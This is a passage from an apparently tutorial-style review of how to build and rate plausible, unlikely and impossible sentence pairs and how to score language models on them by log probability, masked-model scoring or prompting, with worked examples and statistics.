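
### Four ways to make a pair

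| What changes | Example | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what | The teacher bought the laptop. / The laptop bought the teacher. | Every word | Whether the subject is alive |
| One noun | The actor won the award. / The actor won the battle. | The grammar and the other words | How common, long or on-topic the noun is |
| The verb | My dog buried the old waterbottle. / My dog reassured the old waterbottle. | Both participants | How common, long or on-topic the verb is |
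| One noun, with relatedness set against possibility | … discovered by the guest. / … discovered by the medication. | The context | How common or long the noun is |

The laptop sentences come from *Event knowledge in large language models* by Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), which predates the paper about the girl with a beak. Its main set has 391 sentence pairs, adapted from Fedorenko and colleagues (2020). In 128 pairs a person acts on a thing, so swapping the two usually produces an animacy violation. In 129 pairs both participants are alive, as in "The nanny tutored the boy", and the swapped version is unlikely but not impossible. The other 134 pairs are controls in which either order is plausible, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback.

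The two sentences in a swapped pair contain the same words, so neither has an advantage from more common, shorter or more closely related words, and latent semantic analysis would score both the same. But when a pair involves a person and a thing, the plausible active sentence has the living subject, as in "The teacher bought the laptop". A model could therefore choose correctly by always picking the sentence with a living subject, even if it had learned nothing about buying. Kauf and colleagues also wrote every pair in the passive, where that rule picks the wrong sentence because the plausible one is "The laptop was bought by the teacher".

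Swapping the teacher and the laptop turns an ordinary event into an impossible one, so it can't test whether a model prefers an unlikely event to an impossible one. To compare the two kinds of implausibility, Kauf and colleagues had to compare laptop pairs with nanny pairs, which also differ in their verbs and other words. They therefore added two other sets. One has 395 pairs like the actor's award and battle, where a person acts on a thing and the less plausible event is still possible. The other has 38 pairs like "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reverse, where both participants are alive and the reversed event is very odd.

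The award and battle pairs, which Vassallo and colleagues wrote in 2018, are harder to judge than they look. Actors win things and people win battles, so a reader has to consider the actor, the winning and the battle together to see the problem. Replacing a noun also changes the word's frequency and length, which swapping two nouns within the sentence avoids.

Changing only the verb keeps both participants and their order the same, as in the Mandarin sentences that Michaelov and colleagues took from Chow and Phillips. In one set, a student solves, hangs, baffles or restrains a maths problem. A student could hang a maths problem on a wall but couldn't baffle one, even though "baffle" is related to the topic because maths problems often baffle students. The set therefore includes a possible but less related verb and a related but impossible one, like "guest" and "medication" in the English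 cure sentence.

### Matching the words

When the words in a pair differ, the writer has to keep their other properties from revealing the answer. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues started with the 120 sets from Paczynski and Kuperberg and 61 new ones, then rewrote some and discarded others, leaving 155. The table gives the average properties of the last noun. Frequency is the logarithm of occurrences per million words, and the final column gives the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they vary.

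| Type of noun | Letters | Log frequency | Mean rating (1 to 7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 7.5 | 0.88 | 6.7 | 0.61 |
| patient | 7.4 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 1.06 |
| guest | 7.4 | 0.98 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| medication | 6.8 | 0.96 | 1.3 | 0.70 |
| stamp | 6.8 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.14 |

The "patient" and "guest" types match almost exactly because the researchers used the same nouns for both, with each noun on topic in one sentence and off topic in another. They did the same with the lifeless nouns. They also required that, within each set, neither off-topic noun had a higher relatedness score than any on-topic noun.

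These averages suit a brain-potential experiment, which averages the responses to many words of each type. They are less suitable for a test that counts how many pairs a model gets right, because a single pair may still contrast a rare living noun with a common lifeless one, and a model that favours common words will tend to fail that pair. Michaelov and colleagues found that the frequency of both nouns affected how often models chose the possible sentence. A tester can reduce the problem by matching frequency within each pair or, as they did, by including the frequency of both nouns in the statistical analysis.

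Even swapped pairs can contain words that cause problems for other reasons. Kauf and colleagues' sets include "milliner", a rare word for a hat-maker, and the unusual spelling "tour-guide". Neither obviously affects one sentence of a pair more than the other, but a model trained on few examples of a word has little basis for judging what the person it describes is likely to do.

### Other readings of an impossible sentence

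A sentence may have a sensible meaning that its writer overlooked. "The laptop bought the teacher" could mean that a laptop was enough to bribe the teacher. Another swapped sentence in the same set, "The fedora adorned the milliner", makes sense literally, because hats adorn their wearers. Raters scored it lower than "The milliner adorned the fedora", but the gap was much smaller than average for pairs with a person and a thing. Kauf and colleagues therefore describe the swapped sentences in these pairs as mostly, not always, impossible.

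Vega-Mendoza and colleagues wrote their sentences to avoid figurative readings and final nouns that readers could easily take as the start of a compound. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the stamp", which they evidently allowed, could continue as "discovered by the stamp collector", which describes a possible event. Their raters saw each sentence cut off after the noun, so they could have imagined a collector, but the average rating of 1.0 suggests that they seldom did.

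Michaelov and colleagues put a full stop after the noun, so "stamp" can't be the start of "stamp collector". A language model, however, assigns "stamp" its probability before it reaches the full stop, and that probability includes sentences that continue with "collector". If "collector" and other continuations have a combined probability of 3/4 after "stamp", the full stop can have a probability of at most 1/4, which adds at least 2 bits to the surprisal of the whole sentence. A score based on "stamp" alone omits this increase.

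The same is true of a reader's N400. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues showed one word at a time and placed two more words after the noun, so a reader looking at "stamp" could not yet know that "collector" would not follow.

### Collecting ratings for 391 pairs

Kauf and colleagues collected ratings for their main set on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The set has 1,564 sentences, counting both versions of each pair in the active and the passive. They divided these into 32 lists of about 49 sentences each. A list contained only one version of any pair, so a list with the laptop buying the teacher did not also include the teacher buying the laptop. Raters judged how far each sentence was "plausible, i.e., likely to occur in the real world", from 1 (completely implausible) to 7 (completely plausible).

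Vega-Mendoza and colleagues instead showed six native English speakers all five endings of a sentence together and had them rate each one. Seeing "guest" beside "medication" makes even a small difference easy to notice and may encourage raters to score the two differently. This could be one reason why the guest sentences scored higher here but not when other readers saw only one ending of each sentence and pressed a button for plausible or implausible. Ratings from separate lists are closer to what a reader thinks of a sentence seen by itself, but they need more people.

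Raters can also learn to reject every lifeless noun instead of judging the event. In the five-ending sets, every lifeless noun is implausible, so Vega-Mendoza and colleagues added 30 filler sentences in which two lifeless nouns were plausible and three living ones were not. A tester who gives raters a long list of swapped pairs needs similar fillers.

The number of raters limits how small a difference the ratings can establish. Each sentence in Kauf and colleagues' main set received between 18 and 27 ratings, with an average of about 23. Suppose that individual ratings of a sentence have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a figure chosen for illustration. If different people rate the two sentences, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

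1.5 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of raters per sentence. That is about 0.44 points with 23 raters and 0.87 with six. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as reliable, so 23 raters could establish a gap of roughly 0.9 points but not much less. Six raters can still give a good average for a whole type of sentence, as in the table above, because the average covers 155 sentences.

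### Who counts as a rater

Kauf and colleagues recruited 966 people for the main set and kept 658. They removed people who reported being outside the United States, weren't proficient in English, left 20% or more of the answers blank, or failed attention checks such as "Please select the leftmost option". They also removed people whose ratings of the plausible and implausible versions differed by less than one point for pairs with a person and a thing. Payment did not depend on this last rule, so raters had no financial reason to exaggerate the difference.

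The one-point rule makes sense as a way to catch people who click at random, but it selects raters by the same distinction that the researchers later credit them with making. For each pair, the researchers averaged the ratings of each sentence and counted people as correct if the plausible version had the higher average. People scored 100% on the pairs with a person and a thing, partly because of this selection.

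The rule probably didn't create the distinction, because it required a difference of one point and the average difference was nearly five. Kauf and colleagues also left the rule out for the cop and criminal pairs, where they kept 96 of 100 raters, and people still scored 100%. But because of the rule, we can't tell how many people fail to distinguish a teacher buying a laptop from a laptop buying a teacher. Some of the people removed may have been reading in the shallow, good-enough way that produces the Moses illusion, and anyone studying human error would want to keep them. Testers can avoid this problem by screening people on other sentences. In *Exploring syntactic and semantic acceptability*, Häussler and Juzek (2021) screened people with four control items chosen in advance and limits on response times.

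The averaging also makes the human score hard to compare with a model's. One careless reader has little effect on an average over 23 readers, so the 100% score describes the group. An individual reader would probably make some mistakes, and the model gets only one attempt at each pair.

### What the raters agreed on

The table summarises the human data for the four kinds of pair. Kauf and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 1 would mean that everyone rated the plausible version 7 and the implausible version 1. The human score is the share of pairs in which the plausible version had the higher average rating.

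| Implausible version | Pairs | Mean gap | Gap in points on the 1 to 7 scale | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | 0.78 | 4.7 | 100% |
| The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 95% |
| The actor won the battle | 395 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 99% |
| The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | 0.76 | 4.6 | 100% |

The gap for the laptop pairs is twice as large as the gap for the nanny pairs, which fits the idea that people reject the impossible more firmly than the unlikely. But the gap for the cop and criminal pairs is almost as large as the laptop gap, even though a criminal could arrest a cop, for instance by making a citizen's arrest. A large gap therefore doesn't mean that an event is impossible, and the size of the laptop gap doesn't show that raters were responding to the broken restriction.

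In about six of the nanny-type pairs, or 5%, the average rater disagreed with the label. Kauf and colleagues had labelled "The orderly assisted the dentist" as the plausible version, but raters found it slightly more plausible that the dentist assisted the orderly. For another pair, raters had to judge whether a pixie mesmerising an ogre or an ogre mesmerising a pixie was more likely in the real world. The labels on such pairs reflect what the writers had in mind, so a model that disagrees with them may be agreeing with people.

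Other pairs have the expected order but a tiny gap. The gap for a neuroscientist overwhelming a lab assistant was 0.03, or about 0.2 points on the original scale, which is far too small for 23 raters to establish. A tester can drop such pairs, or keep them and report model results separately for pairs with clear human preferences. Dropping them makes the test cleaner but removes cases where people are unsure and a humanlike model should be too.

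The ratings seem to reflect the events rather than the wording. Scores correlated at 0.96 between active and passive versions of a sentence, and at 0.90 between reworded versions, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". Neither word frequency nor sentence length reliably affected the ratings. Checking a set this way requires more ratings, but it can catch a sentence that people dislike for its phrasing.

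### What the question asks

The award and battle pairs came with ratings that Vassallo and colleagues had collected by asking questions such as "How common is it for an actor to win an award?" on a scale from very atypical to very typical. A laptop buying a teacher would get the same rating whether the question said "likely" or "common". The two wordings can produce different ratings for events that are rare but unremarkable. Few actors win awards, so someone thinking about numbers could give a low rating to a sentence that nobody would find implausible. The "how common" question is also about actors in general, while the test sentence is about one actor on one occasion. The gap of 0.55 in the table is therefore not strictly comparable with the other three.

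Asking whether a sentence is acceptable, without saying in what respect, creates a larger problem. Häussler and Juzek gave the same sentences to two groups of about 80 British participants. One group rated how meaningful or plausible each sentence was on a seven-point scale and was told to ignore grammar. The other group rated how natural or grammatical each sentence was and was told to ignore meaning. The instructions gave "Jack did his job goodly" as an example of a meaningful but ungrammatical sentence, and "The storm intentionally broke the window" as a grammatical but implausible one.

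The table shows how many points each kind of violation lowered a sentence's rating, compared with a sound version of the same sentence, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models.

| Violation | Example | Cost in meaning | Cost in grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animacy | My dog reassured the old waterbottle and went to sleep | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Contradiction | My sister Jane is married to a bachelor | 3.7 | 1.0 |
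| Extra pronoun | Mary said that this is the girl that John likes her | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Raters only partly separated grammaticality from meaning. The animacy violations lost twice as much on meaning as on grammaticality, but they still lost 1.5 points on grammaticality from raters who had been told to disregard meaning. The researchers had expected almost no correlation between the two sets of ratings (−0.04) but found one of 0.78. They suggest that raters relied partly on a general sense of whether a sentence was natural, and that bad grammar can also make a sentence's meaning harder to work out.

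Animacy violations also lowered grammaticality ratings by about half a point more than contradictions did. This could be taken as mild support for Chomsky's old view that grammar contains the animacy restriction, since "married to a bachelor" is just as senseless. However, Häussler and Juzek tested only eight pairs of each kind, and the contradictions varied a good deal, some depending on chemistry or sports results. Their result matters more as a warning about how to word the rating question. The waterbottle sentences would average about 2.5 on a meaning scale and 4.6 on a grammar scale, so a tester who asked only for "acceptability" could get almost any figure in between, depending on how raters interpreted the word.

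Ratings also depend on the other sentences in the session. If most of them are bad, raters tend to rate the rest more generously. Häussler and Juzek began with two clearly good and two clearly bad sentences to show raters the ends of the scale, and made half of each list anchor sentences of known quality. They also think their mixture of unrelated, mostly realistic sentences discouraged people from imagining a cartoon in which a water bottle has feelings.

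### When the scale runs out

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) examined whether people distinguish between kinds of event that never happen. Its sentences fall into four categories: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Impossible sentences describe events that would break a law of nature, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer". In inconceivable sentences, an abstract noun makes the sentence nonsensical, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". The sigh sentence breaks a selectional restriction, because baking has to happen inside something concrete, but it is not an animacy violation.

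In the first experiment, people reliably sorted the events into the four categories. In the second, people rated how likely each event was, and they rated both impossible and inconceivable events close to zero. Likelihood ratings therefore barely distinguish these two categories, even though people can tell them apart.

This is a floor effect, in which responses cluster at the bottom of a scale and hide differences between the items. One possible cause is that the scale has too few steps. On a seven-point scale, a rater who gives the medication a 1 cannot rate the stamp any lower. But adding steps would not help much if the question itself is the cause. If neither event can happen, the correct answer is zero for both, however many steps the scale has.

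The floor of the scale can distort comparisons even when averages differ. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues found that being on topic raised ratings by 0.6 points for living nouns but only 0.3 for lifeless ones, a statistically significant interaction. The smaller difference may come from the scale, because the stamp-type sentences averaged 1.0 with almost no variation and could not have been rated any lower. The interaction therefore does not establish that relatedness matters less once an event is impossible.

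A language model's scores have no such floor. Surprisal can keep rising from the freezer sentence to the sigh sentence, and from one impossible sentence to the next. Human ratings barely vary among impossible sentences, so if a tester uses only those sentences, the correlation between surprisal and ratings will be weak however well the model's scores track distinctions that people do make.

### Tasks that avoid the floor

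A tester who mainly needs to separate the impossible from the unlikely can label the steps of the scale. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports a study that used five steps, devised by Zhang and colleagues in 2017: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. A rater can mark the guest "technically possible" and the medication "impossible", whereas on an unlabelled scale each rater has to decide what a 1 and a 2 mean. All impossible events still receive the same rating. The labels also combine possibility with likelihood, so the steps may not be equally far apart.

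Asking people only whether an event is possible gives a graded measure if enough of them answer. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces data from Goulding and colleagues (2024) in which everyone said that a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% said so for five days and 5% for five years. The share of people who say yes is most informative for borderline events. It distinguishes poorly between events that almost everyone considers impossible. Cleaning a cloud also got 5%, and a nonsensical event would presumably score no higher.

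Asking people to sort sentences into categories, as in Hu and colleagues' first experiment, separates nonsense from physical impossibility. The tester can label each sentence with its most popular category or use the whole spread of answers. If 60 people in 100 call an event impossible and 40 call it improbable, it has the same most popular label as an event that all 100 call impossible, but the spread gives the model a different target. Lepori and colleagues used such spreads from three studies, reasoning that people's categories need not match the ones researchers assign.

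A tester can order impossible events by asking people to rank them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman did this with 12 nonsensical sentences in *Making sense of nonsense*, also from 2025. Ranking prevents raters from giving every sentence a zero. But it produces an order even if raters see no difference, so the tester has to check that different people produce similar orders before using the ranking as a standard. Long lists are also tiring to rank, and a ranking doesn't show how far apart two neighbouring sentences are.

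Another way to avoid the floor effect is to ask people how difficult a magic spell would be instead of how likely an event is, as Andrew Shtulman and colleagues do. According to the conference version of *The Plausible Impossible*, American adults judged that levitating a bowling ball would be harder than levitating a basketball, although weight shouldn't matter if no contact is needed. Gong and Shtulman (2021), in *The Plausible Impossible*, found that Chinese adults also grade impossible events. Difficulty has no natural zero for such events, so the ratings can spread out. The method works best for violations of physical law. People can probably compare a spell that lets a stamp discover a cure with one that lets a medication do so, but it is less clear what a spell for baking a cake inside a sigh would have to do.

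## Getting a plausibility score from a language model

To compare a language model with human raters, a tester needs a score from the model for each sentence. The tester can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words, or ask the model how plausible the sentence is. The two methods can rank the same sentences differently.

### Adding up the probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model that reads from left to right, such as GPT-2, gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a sentence is the product of these probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

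log P(sentence) = Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token in position t, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Nothing comes before the first token, so testers put a start-of-text marker in front of the sentence and leave the marker out of the sum.

The table works through the laptop pair with invented probabilities. Surprisal is in bits.

| Position | Sensible sentence | Probability | Surprisal | Reversed sentence | Probability | Surprisal |
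|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 1/16 | 4 | The | 1/16 | 4 |
| 2 | teacher | 1/1,024 | 10 | laptop | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| 3 | bought | 1/512 | 9 | bought | 1/16,384 | 14 |
| 4 | the | 1/4 | 2 | the | 1/4 | 2 |
| 5 | laptop | 1/512 | 9 | teacher | 1/8,192 | 13 |
| 6 | full stop | 1/4 | 2 | full stop | 1/8 | 3 |
| Total | | | 36 | | | 48 |
| Average per token | | | 6 | | | 8 |

The sentence log probabilities are −36 and −48 bits. The 12-bit difference means this imaginary model gives the sensible sentence 2¹² (4,096) times the probability of the other. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which multiplies every log probability by about 0.69 but doesn't change how the sentences compare.

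Two of the 12 bits come from the first noun and have nothing to do with buying, because the invented model gives "teacher" a higher probability than "laptop" at the start of a sentence. Five come from "bought", four from the last noun and one from the full stop.

To isolate the effect of the violation, a tester can use the surprisal at the critical word. In a swapped pair, the verb is the best choice because it is the same word in both sentences and already clashes with "laptop". Its surprisal is 9 bits in one sentence and 14 in the other. The last nouns, "laptop" and "teacher", are harder to compare because one may be more common than the other. In the cure sentences, the last noun is the only option.

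Scoring the critical word and scoring the whole sentence can give different results. Liu and colleagues applied the comparisons from the study of the girl with a beak to newer models. Without context, every model gave the plausible sentence the higher probability every time, with either score. The researchers then checked how often an unrealistic scenario made an odd sentence more probable. For the base Llama 3.1 8B model, it did so for 46% of items when they scored the critical word and 38% when they scored the whole sentence. Contexts about an unusual person did so 77% of the time on both scores.

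### Long sentences and rare words

Every extra token lowers a sentence's total, so long sentences tend to score below short ones. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, N:

average log probability = (1/N) × log P(sentence)

*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses this average because it compares two answers that could differ in length. Its Turkish sentences contained a clause that could describe either of two nouns, and only world knowledge favoured one of them. People's choices clearly followed plausibility, but the models' scores followed it weakly or went in the opposite direction.

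Rare words cause a harder problem. Suppose that "milliner" replaces "teacher" in "The teacher bought the laptop". The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "milliner" into "mill" and "iner", whose surprisals here are invented values of 16 and 8 bits. If the other tokens keep their values, "The milliner bought the laptop" totals 50 bits, against 48 for "The laptop bought the teacher". The model gives the sensible sentence a quarter of the probability of the senseless one, only because the word "milliner" is rare in text.

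The average ranks these two sentences correctly, at 7.1 bits per token for the milliner and 8.0 for the laptop. But the ranking depends on how the tokeniser splits words. If "milliner" were a single token of 24 bits, its sentence would average 50/6, or 8.3, bits per token, and the sensible sentence would rank second again.

Another correction subtracts what each token would score from its frequency alone:

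corrected score = (1/N) Σ [log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) − log P(wₜ)]

P(wₜ) is the token's share of all the tokens in a large collection of text. "Milliner" then lowers the score much less, since it is rare everywhere. This score is called the syntactic log-odds ratio. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that it measures how strongly, on average, each word is associated with the words before it. They had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated the token frequencies from a million items of web text.

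### Models that see both sides of a word

Some models, such as BERT, learn by filling in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They have no left-to-right probabilities to add up. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) proposes a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, in which the tester hides each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens:

PLL(sentence) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens)

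To score "The teacher bought the laptop", the tester runs the model once with "teacher" hidden, once with "bought" hidden, and so on for each word, then adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the hidden words. The total can rank two sentences, but it isn't the log probability of the sentence, because each word helps predict the others and is also predicted from them.

Masking one token at a time goes wrong when the tokeniser splits a word. BERT's tokeniser cuts "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and the first piece is easy to guess from the other two. Rare words therefore get scores that are far too high. The problem is large in the laptop and nanny pairs, where Kauf and Ivanova (2023) found in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that BERT's tokeniser splits about a fifth of the words. With this method, sentences with more tokens tended to get higher scores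 instead of lower ones.

Kauf and Ivanova fixed this by also hiding any later pieces of the same word. Hiding the whole word at once instead penalised rare words too heavily. On a standard set of grammatical minimal pairs, their version raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, from 85.4% to 86.7%. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that hides either one token or six in a row, and reports the better of the two scores for each task. Testers who use this variant should decide in advance how many tokens to hide, since picking the better result afterwards inflates the model's score.

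### Why testers compare pairs

The milliner and laptop comparison failed because the two sentences had different words. A fair comparison pairs "The milliner bought the laptop" with "The laptop bought the milliner", which contains the same rare word. If the reversed sentence totals 61 bits, the model ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 11 bits.

Scores for unrelated sentences overlap so heavily that no cut-off on the raw score would separate the sensible sentences from the others. Kauf and colleagues found in 2022 that five models' scores for the sensible and reversed laptop sentences differed by only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the gap in the human ratings. For the nanny pairs the difference was 0.06, about a sixth of the human gap. A model's scores for the two versions of a sentence were also correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95, because both versions contain the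 same words.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain why this should happen. They argue that the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the wording is grammatical. A test of grammar therefore has to hold the message constant, while a test of plausibility has to vary the message and hold the grammar and the words constant.

A higher log probability means that a sentence is more likely to appear in text, which usually, though not always, means that the event it describes is more likely to happen. "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store" because few people are called Cordelia, but it is no less plausible. Writers also tend to report what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows.

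Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from people. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that a model of real text should give some perfectly good sentences very low probabilities, so we shouldn't expect a cut-off that separates good sentences from bad ones. This explains why the scores overlap, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A rater can call a single sentence impossible, whereas a score of −48 bits means little without another score to compare it with. Pair accuracy can therefore support the claim that a model ranks possible sentences above impossible ones, but not the claim that it classifies sentences as one or the other.

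### How much of a score could be luck

Pair accuracy is the number of pairs the model ranks correctly divided by the number of pairs, n. A model that guesses has an expected accuracy of 0.5, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For the 154 English pairs in each of Michaelov and colleagues' comparisons, the standard error is 0.040. About 95% of models that guess would score between roughly 0.42 and 0.58, which is within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5. For their 57 Mandarin pairs, the standard error is 0.066 and the range is about 0.37 to 0.63. An accuracy of 0.60 is therefore distinguishable from guessing in English but not in Mandarin. An accuracy of 0.30 is below both ranges and means that the model systematically gives the impossible sentence the higher probability.

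The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but the models' scores for the active and passive versions of a pair in Kauf and colleagues' main set correlated at 0.79 or more. Counting both versions therefore doubles n without doubling the evidence.

If 35 models all guessed, one or two would score outside the 95% range by luck. Models trained on similar text also tend to fail on the same pairs, so 35 low scores are weaker evidence than 35 independent low scores would be. Michaelov and colleagues allowed for this with a regression that gave each model and each sentence context its own baseline.

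When we test two models on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose that, out of 154 pairs, one model alone is right on 20 and the other alone on 10. Their accuracies differ by 6.5 percentage points, but 30 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

### Correlating scores with ratings

A correlation between model scores and ratings reflects the size of the human preference, but also everything else that affects the scores. In the invented example, the sensible sentences about the teacher and the milliner total 36 and 50 bits, and their reversals total 48 and 61. If raters give the sensible sentences 7 and the reversals 1, the correlation between log probability and rating is only 0.65, even though the model ranks both pairs correctly.

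In Kauf and colleagues' 2022 study, the average correlation was 0.59 for the laptop sentences and 0.17 for the nanny sentences. The second correlation is low, but the five models still ranked between 74% and 84% of the nanny pairs correctly.

A high correlation can also mislead. If half of the sentences are ordinary and half are absurd, the ratings form two clusters, and any score that separates the clusters will correlate well with the ratings, even if it ranks sentences poorly within each cluster. In the *Shades of Zero* experiments by Hu and colleagues, model probabilities predicted people's likelihood ratings over the whole set, but the probabilities varied widely among the impossible and nonsensical events, which people all rated near the bottom of the scale.

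A tester can reduce both problems by reporting the correlation separately for each kind of sentence and by correlating the difference in log probability within each pair of sentences with the difference in rating. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues compared these differences using ratings of grammatical acceptability. They found a correlation, which in English weakened as the sentences in a pair became less similar.

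### Asking the model

The alternative is to ask the model the question the raters answered. In 2024, Kauf and colleagues compared this approach with log probabilities. They tested Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with seven billion parameters, on the laptop, nanny and award pairs. Each model had a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions.

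They wrote four prompts. One showed both sentences and asked which was more plausible. Another asked for a rating from 1 to 7. The other two asked whether a single sentence was plausible, yes or no, and one of these first defined "plausible". The table gives the accuracy of the two Mistral versions on the nanny pairs, where the averaged human ratings were right 95% of the time.

| Method | Guessing | Base | Instruction-tuned |
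|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence log probability | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Choice between the two sentences | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Yes or no, with "plausible" explained | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Yes or no, without explanation | 25% | 14% | 46% |

Guessing scores only 25% in the last row because the model has to answer correctly for both sentences of the pair.

The best figure in the table comes from a prompt, but the same prompt did not help the other models. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four prompts, even though their log probabilities ranked 71% to 79% of the nanny pairs correctly. Across all six model versions, log probabilities ranked 93% to 97% of the laptop pairs and 91% to 93% of the award pairs correctly. Instruction tuning had little effect on most of these figures. The clearest drop was Mistral's, from 82% to 73%, and much of the overall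 gap between base and tuned versions came from sentences in the active voice.

Kauf and colleagues concluded that log probabilities were the more dependable measure. That was fair for small models from 2023, and they warned that larger ones might do better.

Prompts are a problem partly because the model has to interpret the instruction and express its answer as "1", "2" or "yes", as well as judge the sentence. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that these extra demands hide what small models know. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) found that prompted answers agreed less with the model's own probabilities as the question moved further from plain word prediction.

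Models may also favour one answer label regardless of the sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked each question twice, with the sentences in both orders, and averaged:

preference for sentence A = ½ [(log P("1") − log P("2")) when A is first + (log P("2") − log P("1")) when A is second]

Suppose a model is biased towards answering "1" by 3 bits whatever the question, and prefers sentence A by 1 bit. Its measured preference for A is 4 bits when A is listed first and −2 bits when A is listed second. Averaging the two cancels the bias and leaves the 1-bit preference for A.

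### Larger models, and models with hidden probabilities

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on grammatical minimal pairs. Comparing probabilities was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while prompting was more accurate for models of 70 billion or more. So the advice to avoid prompts applies mainly to small models, at least for grammar.

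The two methods still chose different sentences more often than their high accuracy would suggest. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model trained from a different random starting point, so a stated judgement does not work as a readout of the model's own probabilities.

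The difference can also change the conclusion about a model. Earlier researchers recorded models' yes-or-no answers to simple comprehension questions and found many mistakes. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports that Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters gave the correct answer a higher log probability than the wrong one on every item.

Testers have to ask many commercial models for a judgement directly, because the companies do not release the probabilities. *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether models understand the meanings of grammatical constructions, used the average log probability for open models but asked GPT-5 which of two sentences, labelled A and B, was more likely. The labels were shuffled at random so that a bias towards A would not favour the correct sentence over the whole test. The bias could still affect any one pair, which asking in both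 orders would correct.

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* that when a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning determines the answer, so a probability calculated without it may not describe what the model would have replied. They instead asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, for a number from 0 to 100, and repeated each question 30 times. The 210 questions concerned everyday consequences, such as whether traffic was worse than usual after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people had rated each question.

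The models' ratings were close to people's for consequences that people found very likely or very unlikely, but the models seldom gave ratings in the middle of the scale, as people often did. Thirty answers from one model almost always varied less than answers from 30 people. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led to strings of meaningless tokens before it produced human-like variety. When 30 new people rated a sample of the items, their averages correlated with the first group's at 0.98, so the spread in the human data is not just noise. Repeated answers from one model are therefore a poor substitute for a panel of raters, though their average can still serve as the model's rating.

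More reasoning effort did not significantly change the typical rating on any of the 30 items Kamath and colleagues checked. It matters more when the sentence is hard to parse. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Claude's accuracy on the hardest questions about heavily nested, implausible sentences rose from 15.6% to 60.8% with reasoning on. A tester should therefore report the reasoning setting along with the prompt. *Arguments that Alter Minds* found that ratings by both people and models shifted when an answer came with a written argument for or against it.

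### Which score suits which claim

| Claim about the model | Suitable score | Human measure to set beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Its predictions favour possible events over impossible ones | Sentence log probability, compared within pairs | Labels that ratings support |
| A word is as unexpected for it as for a reader | Surprisal at that word | N400 or reading time at the word |
| It can tell a user whether an event is plausible | Stated choice or rating | Ratings collected with the same question |

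Testing the first two claims requires access to the model's probabilities, and base models are the natural choice because they haven't been further trained to give approved answers. The third claim is about what users see, so the tester should use the model people use, with its normal settings. The prompt can also include the raters' instruction to consider only the real world.

A model that fails on one score may still pass on another. Its probabilities may favour the medication over the guest as the discoverer of a cure, even though it answers, when asked, that only the guest could have discovered it. Conversely, Falcon's and MPT's probabilities ranked most events correctly, but their prompted answers about the same events were no better than guesses. Researchers such as Lepori and colleagues use neither score and look for plausibility in a model's internal states.

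## Testing models on plausible, unlikely and impossible sentences

Language models usually rank a plausible sentence above an impossible one. They are less reliable at ranking a plausible sentence above an unlikely one, and often worse still at ranking an unlikely sentence above an impossible one. Most of the tests behind these findings used base models released between 2018 and 2024 and scored them by the probability they gave each sentence.

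### Typical events against impossible and unlikely ones

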